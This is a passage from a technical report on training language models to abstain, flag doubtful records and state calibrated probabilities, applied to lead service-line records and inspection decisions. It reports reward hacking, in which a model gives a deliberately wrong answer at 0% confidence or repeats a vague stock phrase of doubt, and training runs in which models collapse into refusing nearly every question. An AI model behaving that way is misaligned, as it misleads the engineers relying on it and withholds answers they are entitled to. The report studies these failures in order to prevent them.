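If all eight replies are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For Mill Street, a model with the card in view will probably reply "copper" all eight times and never produce the flag that would score better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with Granite, a model with 2 billion parameters. Granite almost never abstained on maths problems, and reinforcement learning alone did not change that. When it was first fine-tuned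 on examples that included "I don't know" and then trained with reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39%. A utility would likewise have to fine-tune its model on written flags before a reward could strengthen them.

### Trading right answers for fewer wrong ones

Mohamadi and colleagues call their version of this training Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, varying the penalty for wrong answers between runs. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, fewer than 2% of its replies were wrong. It abstained on roughly 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so it had learned to tell them apart. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

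They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on harder maths problems, where the drawback of caution is easier to see. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.3% and right answers by only about one percentage point, so the model lost one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.8%, but right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. The model therefore lost three right answers for each wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

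Asking again after an abstention recovered many of the lost answers. With up to 64 attempts per puzzle, the share of right answers from the model trained with a penalty of 1 rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, though wrong answers also increased. This works for puzzles because a new attempt may find a better line of reasoning. A second attempt at the Mill Street question would rely on the same card, so an abstention there should trigger another search or a site visit instead.

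The puzzles and maths problems contain everything needed to solve them, so the model learned to recognise when its own reasoning was likely to fail. This is a different skill from noticing that a record is missing information.

### Rewarding the reason as well as the refusal

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) comes closer to training a model to flag gaps. The authors trained Qwen2.5-3B partly on questions with something missing, such as a maths problem that asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. A reply of "I don't know" to such a question earned 0.3. The reply earned another 0.7 if it also named the missing item and a small checking model judged that this explanation matched the reference. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal −1.

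This discourages vague refusals. Suppose the model would get an answerable question right half the time. If it can name what is missing, it gains by abstaining when the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 60%, compared with 83% if it can't.

The training began with about 4,600 written examples and continued with reinforcement learning, in which roughly 30% of the questions were unanswerable. The results on a separate test were:

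| | Original model | Written examples only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstains | 9% | 52% | 68% |
| Unanswerable: abstains and names what is missing | 1% | 37% | 55% |
| Answerable: right | 49% | 55% | 57% |
| Answerable: needlessly abstains | 19% | 17% | 20% |

The model learned to name the missing item mostly from the written examples. When the researchers skipped them, it still abstained on 65% of the unanswerable questions but correctly named the missing item in only 8.5%. When they kept the examples but removed the extra reward for the explanation, the rate of correctly naming the missing item fell from 55% to 50%.

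Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the original model's share of correct explanations to 44% without any training. A much larger Qwen model with the same prompt reached 60%, higher than Abstain-R1.

A pipe assistant could easily learn a set phrase of doubt in the same way. If any mention of possible changes earns the flag's score, the easiest way to get it is to write "this record may be outdated", which tells the engineer nothing. The scoring should therefore check the flag's reason against the file. A flag for 14 Mill Street that cites the 1987 contract would get full marks, while one that cites the Bridge Street contract would get little or nothing. The check also needs testing, since a lenient judge would reward reasons that only sound plausible.

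Abstain-R1 is also limited for this purpose because its scoring requires somebody to label each question as answerable or not, and it penalizes abstaining on an answerable question more than giving a wrong answer. A question about a card that lists copper looks answerable, so this scoring would push the model to state the entry without reservation.

### Outdated facts and the missing retrieval test

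A fixed reward for abstaining is the same for easy and hard questions. *TIAR*, by Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), instead adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of every abstention, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers in the group of replies that were right. In the earlier group of eight, two of six attempts were right, so $\hat{p}$ is a third and each abstention's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63. If every attempt is right, the adjustment is −1.

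The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions and tested them on *AbstentionBench*. The adjusted method beat the plain scheme of 1, 0 and −1 on 17 of 31 datasets, a modest improvement from a single training run. In the category for outdated facts, which uses questions about things that change over time, it didn't help:

| Abstention score (F1) on outdated facts | Plain scheme | TIAR |
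|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1 | 80.4 |

The differences are too small to show that TIAR made things worse. A plausible reason it brought no gain is that the adjustment rewards abstaining when a model's attempts tend to be wrong by the answer key. If a model gives the same outdated answer every time, and that answer was still current when somebody wrote the key, the adjustment discourages doubt about it.

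Pan and colleagues leave retrieval to future work, where they want abstention to depend on whether the documents are sufficient. The closest attempt appears to be a July 2026 study of search agents, models that search repeatedly before they answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia for questions that need several facts. Before the training, they estimated each question's success rate $p$ and set the basic reward for abstaining to

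$1 - p^{\gamma}$.

The courage factor, $\gamma$, worked best at 0.2. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than expected and raises it when it abstains too little. Compared with training that gave no reward for abstaining, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 56% to 66%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%.

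At a courage factor of 0.2, the basic reward favors answering once the chance of being right exceeds about 25%. That threshold may suit trivia, but it is far too low for questions about lead pipes. The study also tested only whether the agent had found enough evidence to answer. Nobody seems to have used this kind of training to make a model less likely to rely on a retrieved document that answers the question clearly but is out of date.

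### When the model refuses everything

The search-agent study also shows that such training can easily fail. When the researchers gave a model without preparatory fine-tuning a fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining, it ended up refusing 99.9% of the questions. Refusing is easy to learn and always earns the reward, while a successful search takes many steps.

Jha and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one on medical exam questions, and varied the reward for abstaining. Before training, Granite got 47% of these questions right and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters got 68%.

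| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance of being right | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen 4B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

In a test of only about 100 questions, Granite began to refuse most questions once the break-even point passed its average accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above the break-even point in every row, and it never began refusing most questions.

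Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why this happens. If answering every question would lose points on average, the model becomes less likely to answer overall. It uses the same weights for every question, so penalties on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Let $\sigma$ be the probability that the model attempts an answer. The training signal that could raise $\sigma$ again is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The penalty for drifting from the original model shrinks by the same factor, so it can't restore $\sigma$ either.

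The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 500 questions that it got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of attempting these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers removed the rewards for the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The experiment shows how the collapse works, but it doesn't show how common it is, because the researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points.

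Flint's copper cards would just meet the condition for collapse at $\lambda = 3$, because 74.9% is below 75%. A model trained on them might stop answering even about pipes a crew had inspected. Adding more well-supported records to the training set would raise the average score for answering and reduce that risk.

GRPO can also cancel the chosen penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If seven of eight replies abstain and one is wrong, the wrong reply's advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 100. Once answers become rare, the model is in effect training with a penalty of 1, and the break-even point falls from 75% to 50%. The copper card would then get a plain answer again. Dropping the division avoids this, although it doesn't prevent the collapse itself. Che and colleagues would have the model answer every question with a stated confidence and apply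 the threshold only when the model is in use.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, by Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), keeps abstention in the training but changes what the training maximises. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and a safe fallback, such as abstaining, $c$. This is the earlier scheme on a different scale, with $c = 0.75$ equivalent to $\lambda = 3$. Instead of the average score, their method maximises

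$(1-c)\log P(\text{right}) + c\log\big(1 - P(\text{wrong})\big)$.

The first logarithm falls without limit as right answers disappear, so training still pushes the model strongly back towards answering. With $c$ at 0.4 and eight replies, of which one is right and seven are abstentions, the right reply gets about 13 times the weight of each abstention.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with one of five instructions in each prompt, ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME, a difficult school maths competition, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and reduced right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. Ordinary training made a smaller model abstain on every training problem. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to control caution through the prompt, but their single model's abstention rate changed by only 8 points, compared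 with 34 across separately trained models. The new objective may explain the difference, though the models and instructions differed too.

The drawback of this stability is that the model can treat identical cards differently. For cards that look identical and are right with probability $q$ below $c$, the formula is largest when the model answers a share $(1-c)/(1-q)$ of them. With $c = 0.75$ and cards that are right half the time, the model would answer a random half of them. Under the simple break-even rule, it would abstain on all of them. In practice the result also depends on how many replies the software samples, but a utility should check for this inconsistency.

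### Abstaining without training for it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) question whether models need to learn abstention at all. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, they train a model only to answer correctly. A separate program then estimates how likely each answer is to be right and withholds the answer if the estimate is below a threshold. The best estimator was usually a probe of the model's internal values.

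A fair comparison has to hold the share of questions answered constant, because a model can lower its error rate simply by answering less. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions, its error rate on them is

$r = \dfrac{r_0}{a} - G_{\text{answer}} - \dfrac{1-a}{a}\,G_{\text{withhold}}$

where $r_0$ is the error rate before any abstention, $G_{\text{answer}}$ is the net gain from answering better, and $G_{\text{withhold}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. If a model starts with 40% errors, answers 70% of the questions and withholds with 84% precision, its error rate is 21%. An answering gain of 5 points would lower that to 16%.

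Those last two values are close to what the researchers measured for TruthRL, the plain scheme of 1, 0 and −1. On average, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer wrong. A threshold on an untrained model's uncertainty reached 84.6%. TruthRL was better only because its accuracy was also about 5 points higher, a gain that ordinary accuracy training can also provide.

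Across three models and three sets of factual questions, accuracy training with a probe gave an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same share of questions answered, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. The bigger difference was in how easily the share of questions answered could be adjusted. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining and retraining usually moved that share by less than 5 points, while the probe's threshold can be set anywhere.

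Mohamadi et al. and Arora et al. both found that training a model to abstain worked better than using a confidence threshold. But they applied the threshold to confidence the model had learned to state in words, and they tested mainly on maths. A probe may give a better measure of confidence than the model's own statement.

An adjustable threshold would suit a utility because the same assistant could require 90% confidence when a crew is about to dig and 50% when somebody is drafting a budget. But the experiments used no documents, and a model's uncertainty is weak evidence of whether a card is wrong. The developer would have to fit the probe to cards that crews had checked. A withheld answer also comes without a reason, so the model would still need to learn to write the flag.

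### An answer key copied from the records

All these methods depend on an answer key, and the cheapest key for pipe records is the records themselves. A developer might take 1,000 cards that list copper, ask about each pipe and mark "copper" as right. Using the scores from the start of this section, the totals would be:

| Reply to all 1,000 cards | Key from field checks | Key copied from the cards |
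|---|---|---|
| "Copper" | −4 | 1,000 |
| "Copper", with a flag | 474 | 800 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

With the copied key, the model learns that repeating the card is always right and that every flag is a mistake. The more elaborate methods don't help. TIAR would score every attempt as right and make abstaining even less attractive. The search-agent method would estimate a success rate of 100% and set the basic reward for abstaining to zero. Its developers warn that misinformation in the documents an agent searches can shape what the agent treats as true.

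Mixing the two kinds of answer key is also risky. If crews had checked a random 20% of the cards and the developer copied the other answers, "copper" would appear to be right 95% of the time. A plain answer scores best above 93%, so flagging would still score worse. Crews would need to have checked about 30% of the cards for flagging to score better. Scoring answers about a pipe's material only where a crew has seen the pipe is safer, even if it leaves far fewer questions to train on.

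## Calibrating the warning and deciding when to inspect

An engineer who reads that a card may be wrong still has to decide whether to send a crew. A probability would help if it measured how likely the pipe is to match the card. But a model that answers "copper" for 14 Mill Street can be almost certain that the card lists copper and still have no good estimate of whether the pipe is copper.

### Sure of the card, unsure of the pipe

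Let $a$ be the probability that the answer matches the card, and $d$ the probability that the card matches the pipe. If the handwriting is clear, $a$ might be 99%. For copper cards like Flint's, $d$ is about 75%. The two combine as faithfulness and truth do in Fadeeva and colleagues' formula. If reading errors are unrelated to errors on the cards, the answer has about a 74% chance of being right (0.99 × 0.75). Misreadings that happen to match the pipe add at most a quarter of a percentage point.

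An assistant that reports "99% confident" has given the engineer only $a$, but the decision depends on the combined figure. The assistant should also record $a$ and $d$ separately, because somebody should look at the scan again if $a$ is low and inspect the pipe if $d$ is low.

Many methods that measure a model's confidence estimate only $a$. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) has a model answer each question ten times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. Training rewards the model for marking an answer "sure" if its group has at least five members, and "unsure" otherwise. Like the earlier check of whether two answers agree, this method can catch guesses from memory but not a wrong card, because all ten answers would probably repeat the entry and the model would be rewarded for marking them "sure". The method also rewards correct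 answers, but that reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model states.

### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose an assistant gives five copper cards a 90% chance of being right and five others a 50% chance. Crews then find that four of the first five and two of the other five are right.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $c$ and the outcome $z$, which is 1 for a right card and 0 for a wrong one:

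$B = \dfrac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$

A correct card at 90% adds 0.01 to the total, an incorrect one at 90% adds 0.81, and any card at 50% adds 0.25. The score, where lower is better, is therefore (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 10, or 0.21.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups cards with similar stated probabilities and compares each group's average with the share that proved right:

$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \dfrac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{share right}_b - \text{average stated probability}_b \rvert$

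Here that is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.5|, or 0.10.

ECE can be misleading on its own. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a model can achieve an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same probability, equal to its overall accuracy. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right card has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for three ways of rating the same ten cards:

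| Stated probabilities | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five cards, 50% for the others | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 60% for every card | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five cards, 40% for the others | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |

A utility will usually have few audited cards, which makes ECE noisy. If an assistant correctly gives 75% to a group of 40 cards, the share that proves right will differ from 75% by about 5 percentage points on average, by chance. An ECE of 0.05 from a small audit is therefore no evidence of a fault.

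### Paying a model for honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning can use the Brier score as part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and earns

$R = z - (q - z)^2$,

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Any other $q$ loses $(q-p)^2$. For a card that is right 75% of the time, stating 75% earns 0.56 on average and stating 99% earns 0.50. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

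The $z$ at the front is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could reply that the pipe is made of glass, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), and found that it can occur on ordinary question sets. Even with the $z$, doubling the weight of the Brier term creates this incentive. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success then earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero.

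Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to penalties for wrong answers. We can treat a stated confidence $c$ as a promise to answer whenever the required confidence $t$ is below $c$, and to abstain whenever it is higher. A right answer then earns 1 and a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$, as in the break-even scheme. Adding up the results for all thresholds, with a weight of $2(1-t)$, gives

$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer, and $-\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$ for a wrong one.

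This is the RLCR reward. Training with it is like training for every threshold at once, so a utility can choose a threshold for each job afterwards.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each depended on two relevant paragraphs. They removed one relevant paragraph from a third of the examples and both from another third, and included irrelevant paragraphs in every example. The model therefore had to learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. The table gives the ECE on these questions and on six other sets.

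| Training | Same kind of question | Other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separately trained confidence estimator | 0.07–0.10 | 0.24–0.38 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR's accuracy on the training task was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary reward, so training for calibration only slightly reduced accuracy. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. But an ECE of 0.21 on other kinds of question is still poor, and pipe cards would be another kind of question for this model.

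Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to improve calibration by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Training penalizes a gap between the two when the answer is right, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On unfamiliar subjects, ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.16 for one model and from 0.22 to 0.17 for another. But the first model's AUROC stayed at 0.54, so its confidence still barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

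Wang and colleagues offer a good explanation for this kind of result. Before training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the replies a model produces, so it rarely gets to reward low confidence. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of maths problems, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a more complete failure, in which a 14-billion-parameter model kept stating 91–93% on average while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. That run was only lightly tuned, so it shows that the method can fail but not how often.

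As a remedy, Wang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence values. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the question's success rate and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. This improved calibration and AUROC with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested. For identical pipe cards, the target should instead be the group's rate, as in the fine-tuning examples.

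All of these experiments used general questions or maths. For pipes, $z$ would again have to come from crews' findings. Even then, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the reward gives a model an incentive to be calibrated but doesn't guarantee that it will be, so somebody has to check its calibration on cases kept out of training.

### Correcting the figures with audited cards

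A utility that can't retrain its model can correct the probabilities afterwards. In the ten-card example, the assistant's 90% turned out to mean 80% and its 50% meant 40%. Replacing the stated figures with the observed ones produces the last row of the table. With more cards, a common method is to fit a curve,

$\log\dfrac{c'}{1-c'} = \alpha + \beta\log\dfrac{c}{1-c}$,

where $c$ is the stated probability and $c'$ the corrected one. It has only two numbers to estimate, so it doesn't need an enormous audit. The utility should fit it on some audited cards and test it on others.

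Recalibration changes the stated probabilities but adds no evidence. If the assistant states 99% for every copper card because it is really reporting $a$, the correction turns every 99% into 75%. The correction also needs inputs such as the card's decade and whether a later contract exists to distinguish between cards.

Groups defined this way soon become small. If 4 of 40 cards from the 1940s are wrong in a town where the overall rate is 5%, neither 10% nor 5% is a very good estimate for that decade. One compromise is to add, say, 40 imaginary cards at the overall rate, 2 of them wrong, which gives (4 + 2) ÷ 80, or 7.5%. Abernethy and colleagues used a more elaborate version in Flint, where a Bayesian model pulled the estimates for precincts with few inspected lines towards the city-wide figure.

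Conformal methods take another approach and turn probabilities into a list of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. A utility that has audited $n = 99$ lines and wants its lists to contain the true material 90% of the time would proceed as follows:

1. For each audited line, take the probability that the assistant gave to the material the crew found, and subtract it from 1. The result is the line's score.
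2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, which is the 90th.
3. For a new line, list every material whose score is no higher than that.

If the 90th score is 0.88, the list includes every material with a probability of at least 12%. For 14 Mill Street, an assistant that gives copper 75%, lead 20% and plastic 5% would then report "copper or lead". The guarantee still holds if the probabilities are poor, but the lists get longer.

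The guarantee is an average over all lines. If four-fifths of the lines are fairly new and their lists are right 97.5% of the time, the lists for the old lines could be right only 60% of the time and the overall rate would still be 90%. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the audited ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A random audit meets this condition for the lines it samples from, but an audit of the places where crews happened to be digging may not.

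*Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* shows how much an estimate can depend on which checked lines count as similar. The study used physical checks elsewhere in New York City to estimate how many lead lines remained among 43,215 addresses that a predictive model had cleared. Estimates that ignored the buildings' age ranged from 1,640 to 2,775, while those that compared buildings of similar age ranged from 1,152 to 1,461. More checks of the same kind would hardly have helped, because random sampling error was only about 3% for any single estimate.

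The study also trained a classifier to tell the checked addresses from the unchecked ones, a simple test that any utility could copy. The classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.753; it would have scored about 0.5 if the two groups had been alike. A score near 0.5 would suggest that the groups were similar, but they could still differ in something the data doesn't record.

### Why a rate fails in the next district

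In the same New York records, physical checks found lead in 2.3% of the lines on Staten Island and 14.2% of those in Queens. An assistant that used the overall figure of about 9% would overstate the risk on Staten Island fourfold and understate it in Queens. Rates varied just as much by building period, from 1.5% to 14.5%. These are rates of lead, which would match a register's error rates if it listed every line as free of lead.

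Building age doesn't fully explain the pattern. Inspections found lead pipes at 3.0% of buildings built after 2000, twice the rate for those built from 1980 to 2000, even though a federal ban took effect in 1986. This is probably because builders sometimes connect new houses to old pipes. An assistant that learned to assume new buildings have safe pipes would miss these cases.

Predictions also get worse farther from the training data. The study tested a simple model that used only location and building type on blocks held out of training. Its AUROC was about 0.73 when the blocks were one or two kilometres wide and about 0.64 when they were five or ten. *A Machine Learning Approach to Identity Houses with High Lead Tap Water* (Hajiseyedjavadi, Blackhurst and Karimi, 2020) found a smaller drop in Pittsburgh, from 0.744 to 0.716, for a model tested away from its training areas. That model predicted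 lead in tap water, which depends on more than the pipe.

Even when a sign works equally well everywhere, the probability it implies depends on how common wrong cards are in each place. In the earlier odds calculation, a renewal contract raised the chance of a wrong card from 25% to 57%. In a town where only 5% of cards are wrong, the same contract would raise it to 17%.

Modelling each neighbourhood separately, as the EPA suggests, reduces these problems, but estimating a precise rate for each of ten neighbourhoods takes nearly ten times as many inspections as estimating one rate for the whole town. Using the overall rate to inform each neighbourhood's estimate, as in Flint, reduces the number needed.

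### When a check is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a record is wrong, $L$ the loss if somebody acts on it and it is wrong, and $C$ the cost of checking. Acting without a check loses $pL$ on average. Checking first costs $C$ and, if the check always reveals the truth in time, avoids the loss. It is therefore worth inspecting when

$pL > C$, or $p > \dfrac{C}{L}$.

Flint's costs provide a real example. Abernethy and colleagues report that inspecting a line with a vacuum truck cost as little as $250. A full excavation that found copper throughout cost $2,500, and a successful replacement cost $5,000. For a crew about to replace a line, $L$ is the $2,500 wasted if the pipe turns out to be safe, so an inspection pays when the chance of that exceeds 10%. With the city's records, the choice would have been:

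| City record | Copper throughout | Average waste without inspection | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 29% | $714 | Inspect first |
| Copper/Lead | 10% | $253 | Almost no difference |
| Galvanized/Other | 5% | $135 | Excavate at once |

The paper's example is consistent with the rule. If 230 of 1,000 homes have safe lines, inspecting every home first lowers the total cost per replaced line from $5,747 to $5,325.

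When a card lists copper, the loss from an error depends on how somebody plans to use the card. If the card for 14 Mill Street has a 25% chance of being wrong and a wrong material would cost a contractor $4,000 in delays (an invented figure), the average loss is $1,000, so the $250 inspection is worthwhile. If somebody is drafting a budget and a mistake would cost $300 to correct, the inspection is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 83%, so it would be wasteful even with the renewal contract on file.

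The loss is hardest to put a figure on when a family may be drinking from a lead pipe. A utility that put it at $25,000 would break even on a $250 inspection if the card had a 1% chance of being wrong, so it would inspect almost any copper card of that age. At such a low threshold, small calibration errors change the decision. An assistant that gives a 0.5% chance of error for cards that are wrong 2% of the time is off by only 1.5 percentage points, but it would advise against inspections that save $500 on average.

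Inspections sometimes fail. If a check succeeds with probability $s$ and costs the same either way, the break-even point rises to $C/(sL)$. Flint's vacuum trucks failed 20–25% of the time, which moves the 10% threshold to about 13%. In Pittsburgh, the water authority lowered cameras into curb boxes, the small shafts that hold a line's shut-off valve. It tried this at about 17,500 locations and got a usable result at roughly 5,600, which would triple the threshold.

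Inspections can also be wrong. Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues report that Pittsburgh's camera inspections had a true positive rate of 97% and a true negative rate of 72%, judged against excavations. If a pipe recorded as copper has a 25% chance of being lead, a camera result of "not lead" lowers that chance to about 1%. A result of "lead" raises it only to 54%, because the inspections also misidentify 28% of non-lead pipes as lead. A "not lead" result could therefore be enough for most purposes, but a "lead" result should be checked by excavation before anybody orders a replacement.

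The rule so far accounts only for what an inspection reveals about one pipe. An inspection may also reveal something about hundreds of similar pipes, and then it can be worth paying for even when $pL$ is below $C$.

### Predicting, digging and updating in Flint

ActiveRemediation, the system that Abernethy and colleagues designed for Flint, chose inspections partly for this reason. It repeats four steps:

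1. A model estimates the probability that each home's line contains lead or galvanized steel. It uses the home's age, value and location, the city's records, water tests and earlier inspections.
2. The system picks homes for vacuum-truck inspection. The choice is partly random but favours homes whose result is uncertain.
3. Crews inspect those homes, and the model updates its estimates with the results.
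4. Crews replace lines at the homes with the highest probabilities, and what they find goes into the next round.

The statistical model combined boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of those before it, with the Bayesian layer that adjusted estimates by area. It did not read documents or write explanations. A language model could plausibly give it extra inputs, such as the date of a renewal contract, and explain its results to an engineer, but the probability would still come from the statistical model and the digs.

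The homes that crews inspect should differ from the homes where they replace pipes. In simulations, inspecting only the riskiest homes found hazardous lines 91% of the time, but mostly confirmed what the model already predicted. Random inspections found them 63% of the time. The preferred method focused on homes with a risk near 70% and saved more money than either.

Abernethy and colleagues report an AUROC of nearly 0.92 in their summary and an average of 0.939 in their results. The model correctly classified 91.6% of 1,606 homes kept out of training. It caught 97% of the hazardous lines but labelled about 27% of the safe ones as hazardous. The results section swaps these two error rates, which is inconsistent with both the summary and the overall accuracy. The test homes were randomly selected from the same neighbourhoods as the training homes, so the model would probably perform worse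 in a new district.

To estimate the savings, the researchers replayed the programme on about 6,500 homes where crews had already identified the pipes:

| | What the city did | ActiveRemediation, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement visits that found a safe line | 18.8% | 2.0% |
| Total cost per replaced line | $5,818 | $5,196 |

Over 18,000 replacements, the difference would come to about $11 million. But the 2% comes from a simulation, not live use. The city let the researchers choose many of the inspections, while politics and logistics had more influence on the replacements. The simulation also left out crews' travel time between sites and was limited to homes that had already been selected for some reason.

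A new contractor stopped using the model in 2018, which provides a rough test of working without it. By mid-December, crews had found lead in only 1,567 of 10,531 digs, or 15%, according to a report cited in WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning*. The rate would have fallen somewhat even with the model, because crews had already replaced many of the likeliest lines and the mayor had ordered them to check every house on selected blocks. An analysis submitted to a court provides better evidence. According to Water Online (2019), it found that the contractor's method did worse than picking homes at random.

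The final count is a reason for caution about using such models to estimate totals. In 2016 the researchers predicted that Flint would need between 20,600 and 37,100 replacements. By July 2025, according to the State of Michigan's *Flint water system marks ninth year of compliance* (2025), crews had checked more than 28,000 properties and replaced nearly 11,000 lead lines under a legal settlement. The State of Michigan (2026) reports that the city has since replaced roughly 500 more. The total is far below the prediction, even though the figures are not fully comparable because the prediction also covered galvanized lines and the settlement didn't cover every home.

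A model with a high AUROC can still make this kind of error, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks homes. Halving every probability would halve the predicted number of lead lines but leave the AUROC unchanged. In the New York audit, the simple model's probabilities added up to about 13% fewer lead lines than crews had found. A utility that uses the probabilities to set a budget or apply the inspection rule therefore has to compare them with the results of randomly chosen digs.

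## Writing the flag so that it survives in the record

A well-calibrated warning helps the engineer who asked the question, but most people who later rely on the answer never see it. Suppose the assistant replies that the 1948 card lists copper for 14 Mill Street, that a 1987 contract casts doubt on this, and that the card has a 57% chance of being wrong. The engineer then updates the utility's register, but the material column accepts only one word from a drop-down list, so the engineer picks "copper".

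The register is worse than before. Like the copied records described earlier, the entry looks newer than the 1987 contract and seems to confirm the card. Anyone who opens the register next year will see "copper", and so will any assistant that retrieves it.

Reminding engineers to copy the flag won't help if the register has nowhere to put it. A free-text notes column is a weak solution because people often drop it when they export the table to a map or send a spreadsheet to a contractor. It is safer to put a short form of the flag in the value itself, such as "copper (1948 card, not inspected)", and the full flag in columns beside it.

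### What the flag should contain

With the invented audit figures used earlier, the flag for 14 Mill Street might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recorded value | Copper |
| Source and date | Tap card, 1948. The search found no inspection. |
| Reason for doubt | Contract of 1987 to renew service pipes on Mill Street |
| Chance that the record is wrong | 57% (plausible range 42–73%), from the audit of cards with a later contract |
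| Check that would settle it | Expose the pipe on both sides of the property line |

The flag should give the date somebody last saw the pipe, not the date a clerk typed the entry. The reason should name a document the reader can open. If no document casts doubt on the card, the reason is that nobody has inspected the pipe and a known share of similar cards proved wrong. The flag should also cite the source of the probability, because a later audit may change the figure.

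The check has to be one that can resolve the specific doubt. Inspecting the pipe by the meter would be cheaper, but copper there doesn't rule out lead in the public part of the line, as in Flint, so the crew might close the flag too early.

A typical bad reply would be: "The service line at 14 Mill Street is copper. Please note that records may be out of date and should be verified before work begins." The first sentence states the card's entry as a fact about the pipe. The second could be said of any pipe, so it gives the engineer no reason to treat this one differently.

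A better reply would be: "The 1948 tap card lists copper for 14 Mill Street, and the search found no record of anyone inspecting the pipe. The utility signed a contract in 1987 to renew service pipes on this street, and about 57% of audited cards with such a contract were wrong. Exposing the pipe on both sides of the property line would settle what it is made of. I suggest this register entry: copper (1948 card, not inspected, in doubt)."

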